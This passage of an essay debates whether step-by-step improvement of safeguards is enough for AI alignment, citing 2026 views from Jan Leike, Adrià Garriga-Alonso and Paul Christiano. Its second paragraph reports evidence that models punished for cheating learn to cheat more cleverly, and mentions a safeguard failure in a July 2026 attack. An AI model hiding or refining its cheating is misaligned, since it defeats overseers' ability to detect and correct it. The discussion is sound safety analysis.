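Some researchers think such work will be enough. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic says developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative work, argues that developers can make many mistakes and learn from each one, since no single new model will gain a decisive advantage.

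This argument assumes that developers notice the failures and that correcting them works. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents evidence that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 partly supports both sides. OpenAI's safeguards didn't prevent this serious failure, but people could still investigate it and respond. Christiano now leads ARC, which Wiblin describes as working on a theoretical backup plan in case current methods fail completely. Christiano's lectures call for immediate measures that don't depend on new theorems, such as shared safety standards and probably a slowdown in AI development.
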